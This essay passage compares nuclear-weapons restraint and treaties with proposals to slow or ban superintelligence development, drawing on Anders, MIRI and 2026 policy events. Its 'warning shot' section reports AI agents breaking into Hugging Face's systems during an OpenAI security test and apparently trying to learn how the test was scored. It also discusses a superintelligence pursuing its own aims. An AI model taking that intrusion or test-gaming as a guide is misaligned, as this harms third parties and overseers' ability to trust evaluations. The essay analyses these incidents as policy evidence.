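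Chips do make the largest projects visible, and Kapoor and Narayanan give this too little weight. But a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, new methods often match the previous year's best model with 10 percent of the computing, or even 1 percent. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, a developer who stayed within the limit of 10²⁴ operations could, after two years, train a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The amount of uranium in a bomb has never fallen at anything like that rate. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research into better methods, and concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

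### Building and using

The most important distinction is between building a nuclear weapon and using it. Governments kept adding warheads for decades while following the rule against firing them. Schelling's convention, Tannenwald's taboo and Paul's tradition all concern use. Deterrence also concerns use, but it requires governments to build weapons so that they can threaten retaliation.

A warhead in a silo does nothing until somebody decides to launch it, so officers have had time to dismiss false alarms. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence could pursue its own aims once it was running, without any such decision, and no leader would have a later chance to refuse. Leaders would then have to show restraint before the system was running, and eighty-one years of leaving finished weapons unused would not be a precedent for that.

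Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the gap exists for AI too, because a company can train a system and then decline to release it or connect it to anything important. There is some evidence for this in OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Restraint in using a finished system protects people only if the system cannot do serious harm while its makers are still testing it.

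Some nuclear treaties did limit building. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best example, since most countries chose never to build the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in almost everything else, expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons and tacitly cooperated to limit the spread. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went further and eliminated weapons that both sides had already deployed. MIRI borrows from both treaties, which are apparent counterexamples to the claim that states never give up a powerful technology.

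These treaties could succeed without being complete. Four more states have nuclear weapons than the 1968 treaty allowed, but it can still reasonably be called a success because a world with nine nuclear states is safer than one with forty. If a single superintelligent machine could kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence that failed four times would not be a success.

A closer precedent for a complete ban is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI. They might reach one after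 a frightening event, but by then a ban could be too late.

Proposals for enforcing an AI ban could put nuclear restraint at risk. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for stopping a dangerous project by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments should be ready to destroy a forbidden data centre even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that a ban enforced in this way would put the world on "a permanent wartime footing". The strike makes sense to someone who is certain that the data centre would kill everyone, but it could be the more dangerous choice for someone who gives that a 5 percent chance.

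### Anders and the AI companies

In a September 2026 essay for Compact, Robert Bellafiore of the Foundation for American Innovation applies Anders's diagnosis to the companies building AI. He starts with Claude Eatherly, who piloted a plane that supported the attack on Hiroshima and treated the mission as one more job. Eatherly later felt such anguish that he ended up in an institution. Anders corresponded with him for years and asked in one letter, "How should one repent 200,000?" Bellafiore fears that an engineer might just as routinely release an AI that turns against its creator. He thinks Anders would not have been surprised by companies whose employees warn of doom while they continue to build AI.

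Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* emphasises Anders's remark that computers "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by with clean hands. AI fits this part of his account better than the bomb did, since a president still had to decide whether to launch. The essay also points out that Anders was not a technological determinist and never excused the people who went along.

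Bellafiore thinks there is little hope of limiting what people can make, so they have to enlarge their moral imagination instead. He extends to AI Anders's claim that nobody can undo the bomb's existence. But Anders was writing about a weapon people already knew how to build. Although many people know how to build today's AI systems, nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, and it is easier to refrain from finding out how than to forget it afterward.

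Anders's diagnosis is also harder to apply to AI, because it assumes that people know the danger, and whether AI poses such a danger is disputed. The diagnosis fits only those who say that the danger is real. Someone who has studied the arguments and thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero may be mistaken, but he is not apocalypse-blind in Anders's sense.

### What people said and did in 2026

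On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make slowing down possible but did not demand an immediate halt.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

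The government's own measures are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step limits what they may build.

Many Americans are worried too. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Anders would have asked whether these people were talking about fear or out of fear, which can't be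 determined from a poll.

Meanwhile, companies kept building AI. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after shelving its predecessor. The pattern resembles the Cold War, when governments took some care over using nuclear weapons while their stockpiles grew.

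### A warning shot

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' computer security skills when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Evaluators at METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

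Judged by how many safeguards were left, this was nowhere near extinction, and at most a near miss for something smaller. But it weakens the argument that a company can safely build first and decide about use later, because the harm came during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people caught the failure early and could correct it, as they would expect. Outside testers had found that OpenAI was not monitoring all the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its most capable models, but by October it was.

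The experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the lesson people draw from the event will depend on how they describe it. They may become more careful if they remember that agents escaped a test, and less careful if they remember that nobody died. California's lawsuit, which alleges that the attack was foreseeable, supports the first description. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such warnings will be enough, and think it quite possible that nothing much will change after the next one either.

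### Blindness, competition or honest doubt

Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, notes that people now debate whether societies are unable or unwilling to control what they have invented. Competition would make them unable. A company that races only because its rivals do should welcome rules that bind them too, since it could then slow down without falling behind. Amodei's proposals and the employees' letter fit this explanation well. Competition does not explain why Amodei opposes a general pause, which would also bind everyone, though he may think other countries would ignore it.

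Honest doubt explains more of the public and political response. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the extinction thesis as unproven, and a government that agrees has some reason to prefer auditors to a ban. Doubt can also be convenient. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. One test of whether doubt is honest is whether doubters support precautions that would be useful if they turned out to be wrong. *Book Review*, a long discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares on LessWrong, calls for governments to start building the ability to agree on a ban and enforce it, without accepting that only a ban can save humanity. The White House accord does very little to build that ability.

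Some of the silence about AI comes from fear rather than apocalypse blindness. Yudkowsky and Soares report that a surprising number of elected officials have told them privately that they see the danger but fear the repercussions of saying so. Each of these officials may believe they are alone, and they could change their behaviour quickly if enough of them spoke up.

Blindness remains the best description of anyone who accepts a high risk, could reduce it at a bearable sacrifice and carries on as usual. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, well above the 600 million in the American war plan of 1961. The researcher at Anthropic who gave a figure above 10 percent may be as horrified as Kennedy was by his briefing, and may stay because he thinks he can lower the risk from inside. His public statement is not enough to establish either,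 and nobody has yet studied the people who build AI closely enough to learn how many have pictured the deaths their own estimates imply.
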